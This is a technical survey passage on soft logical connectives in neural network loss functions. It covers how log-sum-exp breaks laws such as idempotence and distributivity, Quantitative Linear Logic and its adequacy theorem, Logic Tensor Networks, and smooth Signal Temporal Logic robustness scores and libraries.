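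Repeating an operand can change the score even when the formula is idempotent. Idempotence covers only the case where all the operands are equal, and duplicates usually appear alongside different operands. Mean-corrected log-sum-exp gives "A and A" the same score as A, but with A at 0.2, B at 0.3 and p = 10, it scores "A and B" at 0.238 and "A and A and B" at 0.224. The repetition also doubles the gradient weight of A relative to B, just as it does without the correction.

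A conjunct that always holds can matter even more than a duplicate. The specification of classification robustness that Flinkow and colleagues use keeps the comparison of the true class with itself, whose margin is always 0. Under log-sum-exp it adds exp(0) = 1 to the sum, and the score becomes

S = −(1/p) log(1 + Σ exp(−p mᵢ)),

where the mᵢ are the margins over the other classes. At p = 1 the loss −S is exactly cross-entropy, the ordinary prediction loss, evaluated at the altered picture. Suppose there are two other classes, with margins of 2 and 3. Without the self-comparison, the score is 1.69 and the two margins share a gradient of 1. With it, the score is −0.17 and they share only 0.16. The score can never reach 0, and the gradient fades as the network grows more confident, so within a batch the well-classified pictures count for less. That may well be desirable, but it comes from a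 comparison that says nothing. For the piecewise STL connective, Flinkow and colleagues have to leave the self-comparison out, because a conjunct at 0 upsets that formula.

### Multiplying out

The distributive law fails more quietly. Let x, y and z stand for A, B and C on the exponential scale. The two versions are

- "A and (B or C)": x(y + z)/(x + y + z)
- "(A and B) or (A and C)": xy/(x + y) + xz/(x + z).

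When all three scores are 0 and p = 1, the values x, y and z all equal 1. The compact version then gives 2/3, whose logarithm is −0.405, so it fails. The multiplied-out version gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, whose logarithm is 0, so it just passes.

The second version is always larger, because its denominators x + y and x + z are both smaller than x + y + z. It is at most twice as large, because neither "A and B" nor "A and C" can score higher than "A and (B or C)". On the score scale, the gap therefore lies between 0 and log(2)/p, or between 0 and log(m)/p if the bracket contains m disjuncts. The gap is widest when A scores far below B and C, because both disjuncts of the second version then score about the same as A. The formula then amounts to "A or A", as in the opening example.

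The two versions also divide the gradient differently. With all scores at 0 and p = 1, the compact version gives A two thirds of the gradient, and B and C one sixth each. The multiplied-out version gives A half, and B and C a quarter each.

Distributing "or" over "and" fails in the opposite direction. When A, B and C are all 0 and p = 1, "A or (B and C)" scores +0.405, while "(A or B) and (A or C)" scores 0. By the related law of absorption, "A and (A or B)" should equal A, but under log-sum-exp it scores lower than A by up to log(2)/p.

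Mechanical expansion can do worse, because it produces contradictions. For one pair of opposite faces, the dice specification is "(one or six) and (not one or not six)". With logits of 2.0 and 0.5, the network predicts both faces, so the exact score is −0.5. The soft score at p = 1 is −0.38. Multiplying out gives four disjuncts, including "one and not one" and "six and not six". These two can never hold, but each adds a positive amount to the sum, which raises the score to +0.23. Deleting them returns the score to −0.38. For this formula, the original and the two-term version agree at every hardness, since both equal (x + y)/(1 + xy).

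| Law | Under log-sum-exp | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Order and grouping make no difference | holds | none |
| Raising an operand never lowers the result | holds | none |
| "Not (A and B)" is "not A, or not B" | holds | none |
| "A and A" is A | fails | log(2)/p too low |
| "A and (A or B)" is A | fails | up to log(2)/p too low |
| "A and (B or C)" is "(A and B) or (A and C)" | fails | left side lower by up to log(2)/p |
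| "A or (B and C)" is "(A or B) and (A or C)" | fails | left side higher by up to log(2)/p |

Raising the hardness shrinks these errors but doesn't make any of the failed laws hold. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) points out that all finite hardnesses share the same algebra. Multiplying every score by a constant turns the connectives of one hardness into those of another, so a law that fails at p = 1 also fails at p = 1,000. Only the exact minimum and maximum have a different algebra.

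### Fixing the form of a specification

Equivalent specifications thus give different losses, so two training runs are comparable only if they use the identical formula. Exact connectives reduce this problem but don't remove it. With A at 0.1 and B and C at 1, the exact score of "(A or C) and (not A or B)" is 1, while that of "(A and B) or (not A and C)" is 0.1, although the two are equivalent in classical logic. Exact scores of equivalent formulas do have the same sign whenever neither is 0, but log-sum-exp can change the sign.

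A workable routine is to bring every specification into one form before training:

1. Move each "not" to the atoms. De Morgan's law is exact, so this costs nothing.
2. Write every comparison in one standard way. "2y₄ ≥ 2y₅" has twice the margin of "y₄ ≥ y₅", even with exact connectives.
3. Merge nested "ands" into one list, and nested "ors" likewise. Associativity makes this free too.
4. Delete duplicates, contradictory disjuncts and conjuncts that always hold.
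5. Stop there, and use the resulting formula for training, monitoring and comparison.

The fourth step needs to find conjuncts that follow from others, as well as exact copies. In "x ≥ 1 and x ≥ 2", the first conjunct follows from the second, yet at p = 1 it receives 27% of the gradient. To make a requirement count for more, an engineer can give it an explicit margin, which other people can see, instead of a second copy.

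For most specifications, the compact form that the engineer wrote is a better choice than a textbook normal form with everything multiplied out. Each step towards an "and" of "ors" can only lower the score, and each step towards an "or" of "ands" can only raise it, because the connectives are monotone and every "not" already sits at an atom. An "and" of "ors" is therefore the more cautious of the two, but it does not make the score sound, and it can be very large. For example, an "or" of ten two-part conjunctions becomes an "and" of 1,024 clauses with ten disjuncts each.

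### Addition as a second "and"

The list of surviving laws looks much less arbitrary in linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in the 1980s, than in classical logic. Linear logic treats premises as resources that a proof uses up, whereas classical logic lets a proof use each premise any number of times.

Suppose a pizza costs five euros, a bowl of pasta also costs five, and a customer has five euros. The customer can have pizza and pasta in the sense that they can afford either one and choose between them, but not in the sense of having both, which takes ten euros. Linear logic has a separate "and" for each sense. In the first, both parts draw on the same budget, while in the second, each part has its own. The two are equivalent in classical logic, because there the same five euros can be used twice.

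Quantitative Linear Logic, whose training results Flinkow and colleagues report, interprets both kinds of "and" numerically. The "and" with a shared budget is the soft minimum, log-sum-exp, and the one with separate budgets is the sum of the scores. Addition is the usual way to combine independent quantities of this kind, such as the log-probabilities of independent events or the prediction loss and logical loss in the training objective.

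Addition would be a poor "and" inside a specification about margins. Scores of 3 and −1 add up to 2, so a comfortable pass on one requirement would hide a failure on the other. Flinkow and colleagues accordingly build their specifications from log-sum-exp and implication, and leave addition out. In the theory, however, addition does essential work, because it distributes over both soft connectives:

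c + (a and b) = (c + a) and (c + b).

The law follows from the identity exp(−p(c + a)) + exp(−p(c + b)) = exp(−pc) × (exp(−pa) + exp(−pb)) by taking logarithms and dividing by −p. It is the school rule x(y + z) = xy + xz in logarithmic form, and the same argument works for "or". Capucci and colleagues add that once addition of scores is one "and", the log-sum-exp family is essentially the only choice of connectives that fits with it.

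Addition also explains the logic's unusual implication, which scores "if A then B" as b − a, the largest score that can be added to a without exceeding b. Several familiar laws then hold exactly at every hardness. "If A then B" scores the same as "if not B then not A", because b − a = (−a) − (−b). The scores of chained implications add up correctly, since (b − a) + (c − b) = c − a. For example, if "if A then B" and "if B then C" each score −1, then "if A then C" scores −2. Combining the two scores with the soft minimum at p = 1 would instead give −1.69, which overstates how well the chain holds.

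Log-sum-exp breaks the distributive law of "and" over "or", but linear logic doesn't have that law either. Linear logic also doesn't require the "and" with separate budgets to be idempotent, since two pizzas cost more than one. Of the laws that fail, linear logic requires only the idempotence of the "and" with a shared budget, where the error is log(2)/p.

Linear logic also has a second "or". Oddly, for finite scores it is addition, just like the second "and". The two differ only when one score is +∞ and the other is −∞, where the "and" gives −∞ and the "or" gives +∞.

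### Proofs that carry a number

In this calculus every proof has a validity, a number between 0 and ∞, whereas logicians usually ask whether a proof exists. Validities are on the exponential scale, so a validity of 1 corresponds to a score of 0, and a validity of 0 to a score of −∞.

A proof is a tree. Its leaves are axioms with fixed values, and each step combines the values of the branches above it. The main steps are these:

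- Concluding A from A has validity 1.
- Using a lemma multiplies the validity of the lemma's proof by that of the argument that relies on it.
- Reasoning from "A or B" takes one branch for each case, with validities v and w, and combines them into (v⁻ᵖ + w⁻ᵖ)^(−1/p), a soft minimum.
- Concluding "A or B" also takes two branches, one for A and one for B, and combines them into (vᵖ + wᵖ)^(1/p), a soft maximum.
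- Any conclusion at all has a proof of validity 0.

The last rule does no harm, because the proofs it supplies have validity 0. The calculus needs it to complete branches that may have no other proof. For example, to conclude "A or B" from A alone, one branch proves A from A with validity 1. The other must prove B from A, which may be impossible by the other rules, so the last rule supplies a proof with validity 0. The total validity is (1 + 0)^(1/p) = 1, as it should be.

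A proof of A from "A or A" shows how idempotence fails. The proof has two cases, each with validity 1, so its validity is 2^(−1/p), which is 0.5 at p = 1. The logarithm of 2^(−1/p) is −log(2)/p, which is the error in the score of "A and A".

The provability of a statement is the highest validity of any of its proofs. In the resource reading, provability is an exchange rate, so if a pizza costs five euros, the provability of "pizza" from "one euro" is 1/5.

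Capucci and colleagues prove that any proof that uses lemmas can be turned into one that does not, with a validity at least as high. Logicians call this cut elimination and treat it as a basic test of whether a set of rules is coherent. It implies that "false" has provability 0, so the calculus is consistent. It also implies that only finitely many proofs need checking to find the best one, so a program can compute provability. Bailitis and colleagues have since formalised the calculus in Rocq, including cut elimination.

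Affeldt and colleagues constructed such calculi for DL2 and for the exact version of the STL scores. They argue that the smooth STL connective is unlikely to have one, because it is not associative and calculi of this type write premises as a list without brackets.

### Softales

The exact maximum is a least upper bound, but log-sum-exp is not, because it exceeds the maximum. Capucci and colleagues recover the idea of a least upper bound by changing what "below" means. In an ordinary order, a either lies below b or doesn't. Their structure, which they call a softale, replaces this yes or no with a number. For scores, that number is b − a, which is positive if a lies below b and negative if above.

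The rules for an order then become rules about numbers. Every a is below itself to a degree of at least 0. The degree to which a is below c is at least the sum of the degrees to which a is below b and b is below c. This resembles the triangle inequality for distances, an analogy F. William Lawvere drew in 1973.

An "or" in a softale must meet two conditions. It must be an upper bound, meaning that c lies below "a or b" at least to the degree given by the soft maximum of a − c and b − c. It must also be the least upper bound, meaning that "a or b" lies below c at least to the degree given by the soft minimum of c − a and c − b. Log-sum-exp meets both conditions with equality. For example, 0 is an ordinary upper bound of 0 and 0, but their soft "or" is log(2)/p, which lies below 0 to degree −log(2)/p. This degree equals the soft minimum of 0 and 0.

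In an ordinary lattice, one combined condition would be enough, because each of the two conditions can be recovered from it. That argument uses idempotence in one direction and the distribution of "and" over "or" in the other. A softale need not satisfy either law, so its definition has to list both conditions. Log-sum-exp still gives a well-defined pair of connectives without these laws, but the theory is longer.

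### What happens as p grows

As the hardness increases, the soft calculus approaches an ordinary logic called multiplicative-additive linear logic. This is the part of linear logic that has both kinds of "and" and "or" but no operator for copying premises. Capucci and colleagues use a variant that also allows two unrelated proofs to be placed side by side. They prove in their approximation theorem that the provability of any statement at hardness p converges, as p increases, to its provability in the version of the calculus with exact minimum and maximum. They also prove that a statement has a proof in multiplicative-additive linear logic exactly when its provability with exact connectives is at least 1.

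For example, ordinary linear logic proves "A, given A or A". With the soft "or", its provability is 0.5 at p = 1, 0.933 at p = 10 and 0.993 at p = 100, and it approaches 1 as p grows.

A third theorem is that, for every finite hardness p, a statement has a proof in the ordinary logic exactly when its provability at p is greater than 0. The hardness therefore affects how provable a statement is, but not whether it is provable. For example, "B, given A", with A and B unrelated, has provability 0 at every p.

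These theorems concern statements whose atoms have not yet been assigned values. They show that log-sum-exp softens a recognised logic rather than an arbitrary set of formulas. The log(n)/p bounds, rather than these theorems, show how large p must be for a particular network.

### What a loss value means

Capucci and colleagues connect the calculus with training by assigning numbers to its atoms. For a given network and input, each output and each label becomes an atom, with an axiom that fixes its value. The label value is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and these become 0 and −∞ on the score scale. A clause such as "if the label is a boot, then …" therefore scores +∞ on a picture of a coat and has no effect on the conjunction. This justifies the shortcut of keeping only the half of the clothing specification that applies to the picture.

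The adequacy theorem says that, for every formula, every input and every hardness,

exp(−loss) = provability of the formula from those axioms.

One can always build a proof with validity exp(−loss) by following the structure of the formula, and a soundness result shows that no other proof has higher validity. This result depends on the axioms that give the atoms their numerical values. Addition distributes over the soft "and" for all numbers, but one direction of that law has provability 0 when the atoms are unrelated and have no values. Without the axioms, then, the calculus cannot prove some facts that are true of every network.

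For the coat picture, the comparison between coat and boot has a margin of −0.6, so its provability is exp(−0.6) = 0.55. Class probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, so the network assigns coat 0.55 times the probability of boot. For the whole formula at p = 1, exp(−loss) is 0.42, which is the ratio of coat's probability to that of all three kinds of footwear together. With exact connectives the value is 0.55, the ratio to the strongest rival alone. The loss at p = 1 therefore expresses a stricter requirement than the engineer wrote, since a value of at least 1 requires coat to be at least as likely as the three footwear classes combined, and not just as likely as each of them.

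Capucci and colleagues contrast this with DL2, where only a loss of exactly 0 has a logical meaning. They overstate the problem when they argue that the loss never reaches 0 in practice, because it does so on every picture that satisfies a specification like the clothing one. But their criticism holds for violations, since DL2's theorem gives no meaning to the difference between a loss of 0.9 and one of 0.6.

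Because the axioms copy the network's outputs and the rules copy the connectives, the theorem mainly shows that the calculus matches the loss. Capucci and colleagues present it as a formal reason for minimising the loss, because satisfaction rises as the loss falls. That relationship follows directly from their definition of satisfaction as exp(−loss), so it doesn't establish that training brings the network closer to meeting the original, true-or-false specification. That depends on the gap between the soft and the exact score.

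### The yes-or-no version says very little

Capucci and colleagues also derive a traditional verdict, under which a network satisfies a formula if its provability is greater than 0. Every formula built from logits using "and", "or", "not", addition and implication passes this test, because logits are finite, these operations turn finite scores into finite scores, and the exponential of a finite number is always positive.

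On the coat picture, the clothing formula passes with 0.42, although the network rates the boot above the coat. Its negation passes with 1/0.42 = 2.35. "The coat logit exceeds the boot logit by at least 100" also passes, with a provability of about 10⁻⁴⁴. Only an atom or constant at −∞, such as the claim that this picture's label is "boot", can bring the value down to 0. The verdict can therefore detect formulas that the labels or constants rule out, but not a wrong prediction.

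The threshold makes sense in its original setting, where atoms have no values and a provability of 0 means that the conclusion does not follow from its premises, as with "B, given A". Once A and B have finite scores a and b, the same statement has provability exp(b − a), which is always greater than 0.

The useful threshold is 1, which corresponds to a score of 0. With exact connectives, it separates true formulas from false ones, except in border cases. At finite hardness, the soft "or" still produces false passes, and the adequacy theorem does not remove them. Flinkow and colleagues state that they have no bounds relating the loss value to the truth of the specification. The interval calculus in the previous section provides such bounds for a single input.

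### From one input to every input

The theory covers only propositional formulas, meaning formulas without "for all" over an infinite set. A "for all" over ten classes is allowed because it is a conjunction of ten parts. Requiring a formula to hold for every picture in the cube involves infinitely many pictures, so Capucci and colleagues leave that "for all" to the adversarial search and apply the theorem to one picture at a time. exp(−loss) is therefore the provability of the specification at the picture the search found, and other pictures in the cube may have lower values.

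They plan to add soft quantifiers, following ideas in Capucci's *On Quantifiers for Quantitative Reasoning* (2024). A soft "for all" would be an integral over a probability distribution, with a hardness of its own. In terms of scores, the natural formula is

−(1/p) log of the average of exp(−p S(x)),

which is mean-corrected log-sum-exp with infinitely many operands. Each variable could have its own hardness, so one formula could mix soft and exact quantifiers. Capucci and colleagues see such a mixture in the training objective already: they read the worst case over the cube as a "for all" of infinite hardness, and the average over the training pictures as one of hardness 1. The second reading does not match the formula above, where hardness 1 gives the logarithm of an average exponential and the plain average appears only as p approaches 0.

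A soft "for all" over the cube would also inherit the weakness of mean-corrected log-sum-exp, which errs upwards. Suppose a specification scores −1 on one millionth of the cube and +1 everywhere else. At p = 10 the formula gives +0.38, a clear pass, although the cube contains violations. The score becomes negative only when p is above about 13.8, and a smaller region of failure would require a larger p. "For all" therefore has to stay exact to give a guarantee over the cube.

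The mathematics of soft quantifiers is also unfinished. In ordinary logic, rules tie "for all" to the formulas it ranges over, much as the least-upper-bound property ties "or" to its operands. Attempts in the 2024 work to give the integrals used as soft quantifiers a corresponding property met obstacles, and Capucci and colleagues list this as their next task.

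## Applying soft connectives to batches and time steps

Suppose a robot stays exactly 0.3 metres from a wall for ten seconds. "Always clear of the wall" is a conjunction with one conjunct per time step. Every conjunct here scores 0.3, so the exact minimum is 0.3 however many samples the program takes. With ten samples, the log-sum-exp soft minimum at p = 10 is 0.3 − log(10)/10 ≈ 0.07, but with a hundred it is 0.3 − log(100)/10 ≈ −0.16, and the same motion fails.

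The error also grows with batch size when log-sum-exp computes "for all" over a batch. If all examples score alike, the result is 0.42 below the minimum for a batch of 64 and 0.69 below it for a batch of 1,024. Scores from runs with different batch sizes are therefore not comparable, even if the networks are identical.

The size of the offset depends on how many operands lie close to the minimum. At p = 10, an operand tied with the minimum adds 1 to the sum inside the logarithm, one 0.1 higher adds 0.37, and one 0.5 higher adds 0.007. A long list with one clear minimum has almost no offset. Training tends to raise the lowest operand until others are equally low, so the offset can grow as the network improves.

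Mean-corrected log-sum-exp removes the offset for tied scores, so the robot scores 0.3 at any sampling rate. But it adds log(n)/p even when only one operand is near the minimum. If the robot has a margin of 0.5 at 99 steps and −0.4 at one, the corrected score at p = 10 is +0.06, which counts as a pass. With one step at −0.4 and the rest at 0.5, the score is positive for any list of 55 steps or more. A longer list can pass with a deeper violation.

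### "For all" in Logic Tensor Networks

Logic Tensor Networks (LTN), a framework that Serafini and d'Avila Garcez introduced in 2016, trains networks on rules about whole sets of objects. A network gives each basic statement a truth value between 0 and 1, and a variable such as x stands for a batch of examples. "Exists" and "for all" then combine the truth values across the batch. One version of the framework uses power means. "Exists" is the power mean of the truth values, and "for all" is 1 minus the power mean of the shortfalls:

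1 − ((1/n) Σ (1 − aᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p).

If every example has the truth value 0.9, the result is 0.9 for any batch size. If 63 examples are completely true and one is completely false, the formula gives 0.875 at p = 2 and 0.5 at p = 6, while the exact minimum is 0. In a batch of 1,024 with one false example, the values rise to 0.97 and 0.69.

The same average can also combine whole rules, where it can do more harm. Badreddine and colleagues tested this on PASCAL-Part, a set of photographs with boxes drawn around objects and their parts. A network had to name each object and decide which boxes were parts of which others, with labels for only 5% of the training data. Three constraints covered the labelled examples, and 57 rules expressed facts such as "a cap can only be part of a bottle". The table gives the accuracy on object types and the number of predictions that broke the part-of rules, averaged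 over five runs.

| Version | Type accuracy | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|
| Power means, p = 2 | 1.9% | 1,196 |
| Power means, p = 6 | 34.5% | 24,325 |
| Product connectives | 53.4% | 16,313 |
| logLTN | 55.5% | 10,708 |

At p = 2, the network broke the fewest rules but learned almost nothing. It classified every object as a type that few rules mention, such as background, and predicted that no object was part of another. These predictions satisfied the 57 rules but not the three constraints that came from the labels. If the 57 rules are completely true and the three constraints completely false, the power mean gives the whole collection a truth value of 0.78 at p = 2 and 0.39 at p = 6. The higher setting avoided this collapse, but Badreddine and colleagues found that it could overfit outliers and made training unstable on other tasks.

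### Working with log truth values

The logLTN system replaces truth values with their logarithms. "And" adds the logarithms, which corresponds to multiplying the truth values, and "for all" averages the logarithms. "Or" and "exists" use mean-corrected log-sum-exp, which keeps log truth values at or below 0.

Without the correction, the result for a long list can far exceed that limit. Suppose "some sample belongs to this cluster" ranges over 801 samples, each with log truth −0.1. At p = 1, plain log-sum-exp gives 6.59, or a truth value of 725. The corrected form gives −0.1, or a truth value of 0.90. In the experiments, the uncorrected version assigned some collections of rules a log truth of 5, or a truth value of about 148.

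As usual, the correction makes the truth value too low when only one disjunct is true. If one of the 801 samples certainly belongs to the cluster and the others certainly don't, "exists" gets a truth value of 1/801 at p = 1 and 0.51 at p = 10.

Computing "for all" as an average rather than a sum also keeps rules over long lists from outweighing rules over short ones. In one experiment, a network had to sort 801 tissue samples into five clusters by their gene activity, without labels. The rules were that every sample belongs to some cluster, that every cluster contains some sample, and that very similar samples share a cluster. A sum of log truth values has 801 terms for "every sample" and five for "every cluster", so the first rule's gradient gets about 160 times the total weight. Averaging gives the two rules equal weight.

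In a second experiment, the network learned to read handwritten digits from pairs of two-digit numbers labeled only with their sum. The rule was that the pictures must match some combination of digits that gives this sum. In the table, the clustering score measures agreement with the five known cancer types, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The other columns give test accuracy.

| Version | Clustering | Sums, 1,500 examples | Sums, 15,000 examples |
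|---|---|---|---|
| logLTN | 0.71 | 88.3% | 95.6% |
| logLTN without the mean correction | 0.72 | 75.4% | 95.3% |
| logLTN with an exact maximum | 0.35 | 48.4% | 80.8% |
| logLTN with "for all" as a sum | 0.36 | 88.5% | 95.6% |
| Product connectives | 0.37 | 88.4% | 95.4% |
| Power means, p = 2 | 0.71 | 62.8% | 80.3% |
| Power means, p = 6 | 0.62 | 30.5% | 95.1% |

Softening the maximum made the largest difference. With an exact maximum, "exists" trains only the example that currently scores highest, so a poor initialization can determine the result of the whole run. Averaging mattered only for clustering, the task with lists of different lengths. The product version, which also adds logarithms for "for all", did not enforce the rule that every cluster must contain a sample.

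The mean correction probably did not cause the gap between 75.4% and 88.3%. In both tasks, the soft "or" and "exists" feed only into averages, so the correction shifts the loss by a constant and does not change the gradient. The nearly equal clustering scores, 0.71 and 0.72, are consistent with this. The 75.4% is a mean of five runs with a standard deviation of 30 points, which would fit four normal runs and one that failed almost completely. Badreddine and colleagues suspect that the unbounded maximum failed in an edge case, but an unlucky starting point could have had the same effect. The correction is still necessary to read the result as a truth value.

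A single failure also has little effect on the value of an average of logarithms, but it shows clearly in the gradient. If one example in a batch of 64 has the truth value 0.01 and the others are completely true, the average corresponds to a truth value of 0.93. The derivative of the average with respect to a truth value x is 1/(64x), which is 1.56 for the failed example and 0.016 for each of the others. With power means at p = 2, the derivative for the failed example would be only 0.125.

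Rounding can cause errors when computing the log truth of a negation. If a network computes a truth value by applying the S-shaped sigmoid function to an output of 20, the value rounds to exactly 1 in single precision. The log truth of its negation is then minus infinity instead of −20. logLTN avoids this by subtracting the network's output from the log truth of the original statement, which is algebraically the same. This works only for atoms, so every "not" must first be moved inward. Doing so changes the score, because a product and a maximum do not obey De Morgan's laws. If A and B both have the truth value 0.5, "not (A and B)" has the value 0.75, but "not A, or not B" has only 0.5. Badreddine and colleagues prove that, before the maximum is softened, the rewritten formula never has a higher truth value than the original.

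### Smooth scores over time

Work on temporal logic started with plain log-sum-exp. In *Smooth Operator*, Pant, Abbas and Mangharam (2017) used it to replace every minimum and maximum in the temporal score. They also smoothed the distance from a position to a region, using a sum of wavelets, so that standard optimisers for smooth functions could plan a robot's motion. They proved a bound on the total error, which an engineer can compute in advance and make as small as desired.

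They measured the error on 1,000 random trajectories for each of five formulas and a range of horizons. The typical error was about 0.04 or less. But random motion seldom produces many near-ties, so these figures are weak evidence about the error on trajectories that an optimiser has already improved.

The smooth method's main advantage was speed. In the test, a point robot had to avoid one square and reach another. The comparison program, BluSTL, translated this task into an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables. For a horizon of 20 steps, the smooth method found a satisfying plan in 0.31 seconds on average and BluSTL in 0.96. For 200 steps, the times were 4.2 and 53.9 seconds. The smooth method stopped only when its score exceeded the error bound, to avoid false passes. It could also maximise the score, which took 126 seconds at 200 steps, while BluSTL did not finish that task.

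Log-sum-exp at high hardness shares another limitation of the exact score. "Eventually" depends only on the best moment, so a robot that touches its target once scores the same as one that stays there. *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2019) instead adds up the scores of all satisfying moments. In its example, two signals have the same exact score of 1, but the one that reaches the required range sooner and stays longer has a cumulative score of 7.5, compared with 2.5 for the other. The method totals violations separately so that they don't cancel out the satisfying moments.

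Smoothing makes this sum depend on the signal's length. The smooth version replaces max(0, a), which keeps only positive scores, with (1/p) log(1 + exp(pa)), which is slightly above 0 even when a is negative. At p = 10, a score of −0.1 contributes 0.03. A hundred such steps add up to 3.1, although the signal never satisfies the requirement.

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta used averages instead of sums in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. For "always", their program first checks whether any step violates the condition. If one does, the score is the arithmetic mean of the violations, with every satisfied step counted as 0. If none does, the program adds 1 to each step's score, takes the geometric mean and subtracts 1. "Eventually" uses the same rule with satisfaction and violation swapped. The initial check ensures that the score has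 the correct sign for a signal of any length.

The size of the score still depends on length. For "eventually" over four steps, a signal that satisfies the condition by 0.5 at every step scores 0.5, while one that does so at a single step scores 0.125. Over 100 steps, a single such success would score 0.005. The score also jumps from 0.49 to 0 if 99 steps of an "always" are at 0.5 and the last one drops from just above 0 to exactly 0. While any step fails, the satisfied steps get no gradient, so the paper is wrong to state that the gradient is nonzero wherever the score is smooth.

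The preference for long visits helped against disturbances. A simulated robot had to visit one region during steps 1 to 5 and another during steps 6 to 10. The plan that maximised the log-sum-exp score spent one step in each region, while the averaging plan spent two steps in the first and three in the second. When Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta added random noise to the controls, the log-sum-exp plan failed in 58% of runs and the averaging plan in 41%. A follow-up, *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019), replaces the means over samples with integrals over time, so the definition of the score no longer involves a sampling rate.

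*STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that the arithmetic-geometric score suits reinforcement learning badly because it is not smooth, and that log-sum-exp is smooth but leaves the shadowing problem unsolved. The second criticism applies mainly at high hardness, since log-sum-exp gives every operand some gradient. Uzun, Elango and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures*, tried to meet both criticisms with one formula. Apart from a small constant ε, their "and" works as follows:

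- If no score is negative, the result is the geometric mean of the scores.
- If any score is negative, the result is −((1/n) Σ vᵢ²ᵖ)^(1/(2p)), where vᵢ is the size of the violation, or 0 for a satisfied operand.

The constant ε joins the two cases smoothly, and the result always has the same sign as the exact score. Varnai and Dimarogonas had shown that a smooth conjunction with the right sign cannot be idempotent, and this one is not idempotent near 0. With ε = 10⁻⁸, as in the paper's examples, "A and A" scores only about 0.00002 when A scores 0.0001.

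For long lists, the formula is technically smooth but can change very abruptly. If 99 steps are at 0.5 and the last one rises from 0 to 10⁻¹⁰, the geometric mean rises from 0 to 0.40, and its slope with respect to the last step is then about 40 million. An optimiser approaching the border between violation and satisfaction therefore encounters almost the same jump as with the arithmetic-geometric score.

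The table compares the scores for "always", with p = 10 for the exponential formulas and p = 1 for the generalized mean. In the last column, 99 steps have a margin of 0.5 and one has a margin of −0.4.

| Score | 0.3 at all of 10 steps | 0.3 at all of 100 steps | One violation in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.07 | −0.16 | −0.40 |
| Mean-corrected log-sum-exp | 0.30 | 0.30 | +0.06 |
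| Softmax-weighted average | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.39 |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.004 |
| Generalized mean | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

Only the softmax-weighted average stays close to the exact score in all three columns. It can also hide the violation, but only when there are more than about 6,500 satisfied steps. Its weakness is again the gradient, because in the last column the 99 satisfied steps together receive about −0.1, so training would lower their margins slightly. The two averaging scores have the right sign but understate the violation. Raising the generalized mean's p to 5 changes its score from −0.04 to −0.25.

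Uzun and colleagues compared their generalized-mean score with that of Gilpin and colleagues, which uses the softmax-weighted average for "eventually". A vehicle had to travel from one point to another in eight moves of at most 1.5 units each and pass through a circle on the way. On the initial path, the second point was the closest to the circle. At a hardness of 25, Gilpin's score sent nearly all the gradient to this point, which could not reach the circle within one move of the start, and the plan failed. The generalized mean also moved the later points towards the circle, and one of them reached it. The example shows that Gilpin's score can fail at high hardness, but not that it would fail at a softer setting.

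### Computing a score for every time step

Nested temporal formulas need more than one score per signal. To evaluate "always, eventually in the charging zone", a program must compute the score of "eventually in the charging zone" from every starting time, and training also needs the gradients of all these scores.

*Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone, 2020) presents STLCG, a library that expresses any STL score as a network of elementary operations, so standard machine-learning software can differentiate it. The library reads the signal backwards, one step at a time, and updates a running minimum or maximum. This uses little memory, but no step can start until the previous one finishes.

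Combining time steps one at a time also changes how some soft connectives behave. Suppose ten time steps have equal scores, and the program uses the softmax-weighted average to add each score to a running result. Each combination splits the gradient evenly between the new score and the running result. The earliest time step enters last and gets half of the gradient, the next gets a quarter, and the final two get 1/512 each. If the program averaged all ten at once, each would get a tenth. Mean-corrected log-sum-exp also gives uneven gradients when applied step by step. Plain log-sum-exp gives every step a tenth either way, because it is associative.

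*STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by handling all starting times at once. The library copies the signal into a square table with one column per starting time, masks the entries outside each time window and takes the minimum or maximum of every column in parallel. Each soft connective therefore takes its whole list as input. On a graphics processor, with signals of up to 512 steps, this cut computing time by 78–98% compared with STLCG, depending on the formula and the software.

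This approach uses more memory. When windows grow with the signal, doubling the signal's length makes the table four times as large for "always" and "eventually", and eight times as large for "until". On a CPU, one version of the library took about nine times as long as STLCG for "until".

Masking also makes the time window trainable. Kapoor and colleagues replace the sharp edges of the mask with S-shaped curves, so the score has a gradient with respect to the start and end of the window. In one test, gradient descent recovered the interval in which a set of noisy signals stayed positive. In another, STL scores guided a model that generates robot paths. 52% of the paths satisfied one specification and 62.5% satisfied the other, so each path still needs an exact check.

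To prevent errors in the code, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025), in *GradSTL*, define a smooth STL score in a formal proof system, prove that it is sound and that its derivative is correct, and generate the program automatically from the definition. This rules out mistakes such as the missing minus signs in Gilpin and colleagues' printed gradient. The program can evaluate any STL constraint on any signal, however it is sampled. In a case study, a network trained with it learned to satisfy a given constraint.

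### Why smooth "until" is harder to compute

*ScanSTL* (Alcan, 2026) uses associativity to make the computation fast and keep memory use low. If the grouping of terms in a long minimum doesn't affect the result, a computer can combine neighbouring pairs in parallel, then combine those results in pairs, and so on. Eight numbers need three rounds instead of seven successive steps, and a million need about twenty. A parallel scan extends this to compute the result for every starting time, while total work and memory grow only in proportion to the length of the signal.

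Log-sum-exp is associative, so smooth "always" and "eventually" can use the same scan. For windows of fixed length, ScanSTL cuts the signal into blocks as long as the window, so that any window is either one block or the end of one block plus the start of the next, with no overlap. Overlapping pieces would not change an exact minimum, but a log-sum-exp minimum would count the shared steps twice and lower the score.

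"Until" requires more than associativity of minimum and maximum. Consider "stay near the person until the person is safe". ScanSTL summarises each stretch of time with two numbers. A is the lowest "near" score in the stretch, and C is the score of the whole "until" if the person becomes safe within it. An earlier stretch (A₁, C₁) and a later stretch (A₂, C₂) combine into

A = min(A₁, A₂) and C = max(C₁, min(A₁, C₂)).

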